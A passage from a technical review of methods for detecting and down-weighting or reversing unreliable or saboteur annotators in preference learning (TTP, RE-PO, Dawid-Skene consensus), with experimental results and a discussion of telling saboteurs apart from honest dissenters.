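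Trust also varied with the degree of reversal. In a group of four, the average trust value was 0.84 for the three reliable annotators and −0.84 for the fully reversed one. A reversed annotator with weaker preferences got a value closer to zero. An annotator who reversed a random half of their answers got a value near zero, which is correct because such labels contain no information.

### The robot-control tasks

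For the full test, the researchers added TTP to PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between training a robot and asking for comparisons of its latest behaviour. They used simulated annotators and four simulated tasks: running, walking, opening a door and sweeping an object to a target. On the running and door tasks, three of the four annotators were reliable, and the fourth gave either reversed or random answers.

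When one annotator's labels were reversed, ordinary PEBBLE's performance collapsed, while TTP still learned good behaviour. TTP also did better than RIME, which reduces the influence of suspicious comparisons, and MCP, which trains on mixtures of comparisons to dilute the wrong ones. RIME and MCP treat each comparison separately, so neither can use the fact that all the wrong labels came from one person.

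TTP had less of an advantage over the other methods when the fourth annotator was random, and on the running task it did about as well as they did. This is expected, since random labels mostly cancel out and reversing them gains nothing. Even with a reversed annotator, TTP on this task didn't match a robot trained on the true reward, and its trust values were still changing when training stopped.

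An earlier version of the paper varied the number of comparisons on the walking task from 500 to 10,000, with five annotators. When nearly all were reliable, 500 to 1,000 comparisons were enough. With two reliable annotators and three random ones, performance was moderate at 1,000 and high at 10,000. When reversed annotators dominated, more comparisons didn't help. In some mixtures, performance rose at 5,000 comparisons and fell again at 10,000. The researchers suggest that early mistakes in the reward led the robot to produce less useful clips for later comparisons.

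All of these tests keep each annotator's type fixed. A real annotator may be reliable on clear comparisons and poor on subtle ones, or may understand the instructions only after the first hour. The researchers list this variation as the main limitation of using one trust value per person.

### How few trusted labels would fix the sign?

Determining the sign of the learned reward takes far fewer trusted labels than estimating a flip rate, because there are only two possibilities. Suppose the reward ranks 80% of clear comparisons correctly if its sign is right, and therefore 20% if it is wrong. The majority result from checking it against nine trusted labels then gives the right sign 98% of the time, and fifteen labels raise this to 99.6%. If the sign is wrong, the developer can multiply the reward by −1 without retraining.

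The check should come early when training also generates the clips, because reversing the reward at the end doesn't replace the thousands of comparisons already made between clips of bad behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* leaves such outside anchors to future work, but *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) already suggests first measuring each person on a handful of "gold" comparisons with known answers if good annotators may be in the minority.

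They also suggest that, when no expert is available, a comparison can be treated as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% agree. This can expose an unusual annotator, but it can't determine the sign, because it relies on the majority being right.

### Two older models of a bad annotator

TTP and the most similar methods for language models build on earlier methods for ranking a fixed list of items, such as documents, using labels from a crowd. Chen and colleagues gave each annotator a reliability η, the probability of reporting the true preference. The probability of a label follows the same formula as in the mixture loss, except that each annotator has a separate flip rate, 1 − η. An annotator with η = 1 always reports the true preference, one with η = ½ has no effect on the ranking, and the model reverses the labels of one with η = 0. Training starts with every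 η at 1, which again assumes that most annotators are reliable.

One source of signed trust is *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020). They multiply the difference in score by a number for each annotator, whose size represents accuracy and whose sign represents honesty. They note that multiplying the scores and dividing the annotators' numbers by the same negative constant reverses the whole ranking without changing the loss. They also assume at the start that most annotators are trustworthy.

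The two models differ on obvious comparisons. An annotator with η = 0.1 and one with a trust of −0.78 both pick the better item about 31% of the time when the margin is 1. At a margin of 8, the first annotator picks it 10% of the time and the second almost never does. Signed trust therefore suits someone who has misread the scale but is otherwise careful. It poorly describes a good annotator who sometimes presses the wrong key, because a few mistakes on obvious comparisons lower the trust for all of that person's labels.

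### RE-PO: estimating labels and annotators in turn

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, brought the first of these models to language models. Their method alternates between two questions: how likely each label is to be correct, and how reliable each annotator is. The first step calculates a confidence w for every label from m, the margin in favour of the recorded winner:

w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)].

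The second step uses these confidences to update both the language model and the reliabilities. The language model minimises

−[w log σ(m) + (1 − w) log σ(−m)],

and each annotator's η becomes the average w of the labels they gave. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data, here whether each label is correct, is hidden. To save time, the practical version updates η after every batch, as a moving average:

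η ← (1 − a)η + a × (average w of the annotator's labels in the batch).

The next table gives the pull of one label on its margin, w − σ(m), for three annotators.

| Margin in favour of the recorded winner | η = 0.9 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| −3 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.04 |

The last column is the first in reverse order with the signs changed, so the method learns as much from the backwards annotator as from the good one. The method assigns a label from the good annotator a more than 50% probability of being wrong once the margin falls below −2.2.

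When RE-PO is combined with DPO and recalculates w before every update, these pulls exactly equal the gradient of the mixture loss, with a separate learned flip rate for each annotator. Cao and colleagues also extend RE-PO to other losses by converting the difference between the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse into a probability.

### What the theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring η to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. This holds because the average log-likelihood of the labels, as a function of η, has only one peak, at the true reliability, and every update moves η towards it.

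The theorem requires unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated model (one whose probabilities already match the true preferences), and at least some true preferences that aren't 50/50. So it covers estimating reliability once the preferences are known, but not learning both together. If a model has every preference exactly backwards, the same updates converge to 1 − η, and the method will trust the wrong annotators.

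Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause this failure, and say they avoid it by starting from models that already behave well. But with DPO, every margin starts at zero no matter how good the model is, so the initial direction depends on the starting reliability, which they set to 0.9, and on the majority of the labels.

A controlled test used copies of UltraFeedback with growing shares of the labels reversed to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliability of the annotators closely followed their true reliability, both with a single annotator and with two annotators when one got steadily worse and the other stayed the same.

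### Results on language models

The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| RE-PO with DPO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

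RE-PO also improved the adjusted win rate of three other losses on both models, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, though label smoothing did better in two of those six cases.

The seven-point gain for Mistral is probably inflated. Cao and colleagues tried several values for the starting reliability and for the speed of its updates, and their main result uses the combination with the highest adjusted win rate on this same benchmark. The other seven combinations scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, still 1.6 to 4.9 points better than DPO.

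These experiments also don't test whether it helps to know who gave each label. The datasets don't identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one person and learned a single flip rate. MultiPref is a better test because it identifies its 227 annotators. On that dataset, RE-PO raised the adjusted win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different judge. But Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with ordinary DPO there. A run with one shared flip rate would have shown how much of the gain comes from telling annotators apart.

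### Is a typical annotator 65% or nearly 100% reliable?

On MultiPref, RE-PO gives most annotators a reliability close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Huang, Zong and colleagues studied the same 227 people in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) and got an average reliability of 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8.

Much of the gap arises because the two numbers measure different things. Huang and colleagues compare annotators with each other, using Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. For each annotator, they estimate the probability of answering "A", "B" or "tie" given each possible consensus. The annotator's reliability is the average chance of matching the consensus, so someone who guesses evenly among the three answers scores 0.33, and close calls lower the score. RE-PO has no ties and attributes close calls to the preference itself. It also compares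 labels with a model trained on those labels, so a label the model has memorised will count as correct.

RE-PO's estimates of annotator reliability also depend on their starting value. As Cao and colleagues raised that value from 0.80 to 0.99, most annotators' estimates moved closer to 1. Under the theorem, the starting value shouldn't matter, so there was too little data or training for the estimates to converge. The estimates are useful for weighting annotators, but they shouldn't be read as the share of each annotator's labels that are correct.

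Reversing labels is especially risky when an annotator has labelled only a few comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that most reliabilities below 0.4 came from such people. An annotator who is right 70% of the time and labels five comparisons has about a 3% chance of getting at least four wrong, and reversing that person's labels would turn good data into bad.

Huang and colleagues infer a consensus label for each comparison, drop the comparisons where the consensus is a tie, and give more weight to those on which reliable people agree. They never reverse an annotator's labels. Inferring the consensus raised the share of ties on MultiPref from 12% to 29%. The adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate for Llama-3-8B with DPO rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Unlike TTP and RE-PO, the method needs several labels per comparison. All three need annotator IDs, which many public datasets leave out. For HelpSteer2,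 Huang and colleagues had to use each label's position in the record as a stand-in.

### Saboteur or dissenter?

The most serious objection to reversing an annotator's labels is that a consistent dissenter looks exactly like a saboteur. A saboteur shares the reward R and reports the opposite, which corresponds to a trust of −1. A dissenter reports honestly but has the reward −R. Their chances of choosing A are

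σ((−1)(R(A) − R(B))) and σ((−R(A)) − (−R(B))),

which are the same number. No amount of preference data can separate them.

When 60% of annotators want short answers and 40% want long ones, ordinary training learns only a weak preference for short answers, so the minority still has some influence. Discarding the minority's labels removes that influence. Reversing them is worse, because each label in favour of a long answer becomes a label in favour of a short one. Hiring another person who likes long answers would then strengthen the learned preference for short ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* acknowledges that its method is appropriate only when annotators share an objective, and that reversing a dissenter could override valid preferences.

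One reply is that real minorities seldom disagree with the majority about everything. Someone with unusual political views still prefers a correct date to a wrong one and a clear sentence to a garbled one. If they oppose the majority on a fifth of the comparisons and agree on the rest, their trust stays positive and their dissenting labels count as given. An annotator who opposes the majority on nearly every comparison has more likely misread the instructions. This is a good reply for a broad dataset, but not for one that covers a single contested question, such as when a model should refuse. It's also weaker for RE-PO, which can discount a single label when the model gives it a very low probability, even if the annotator's reliability is high.

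A developer can also forbid negative trust, so that the method ignores a suspicious annotator's labels instead of reversing them. In the earlier example with four annotators, this discards a quarter of the information. That seems acceptable when annotators may have different values, though the minority's labels still have no influence.

Control questions with factual answers, such as the capital of France, would help identify annotators who misread the scale, because differing values can't explain a preference for the wrong answer. Dissenters would answer these questions correctly, but so would careful saboteurs, who can answer honestly when a question looks like a test.

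Another option is to learn several rewards, so that a single reward doesn't have to fit people who disagree. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* cites existing methods that do this, and others that look for minority viewpoints in a crowd. With several rewards, someone has to decide which one the model should follow, or how to combine them.

If only a few annotators look suspicious, the simplest check is to show each of them some of their own labels and ask for their reasons. An annotator who thought the task was to pick the safer answer will spot the mistake at once, and one who prefers long answers will explain why.
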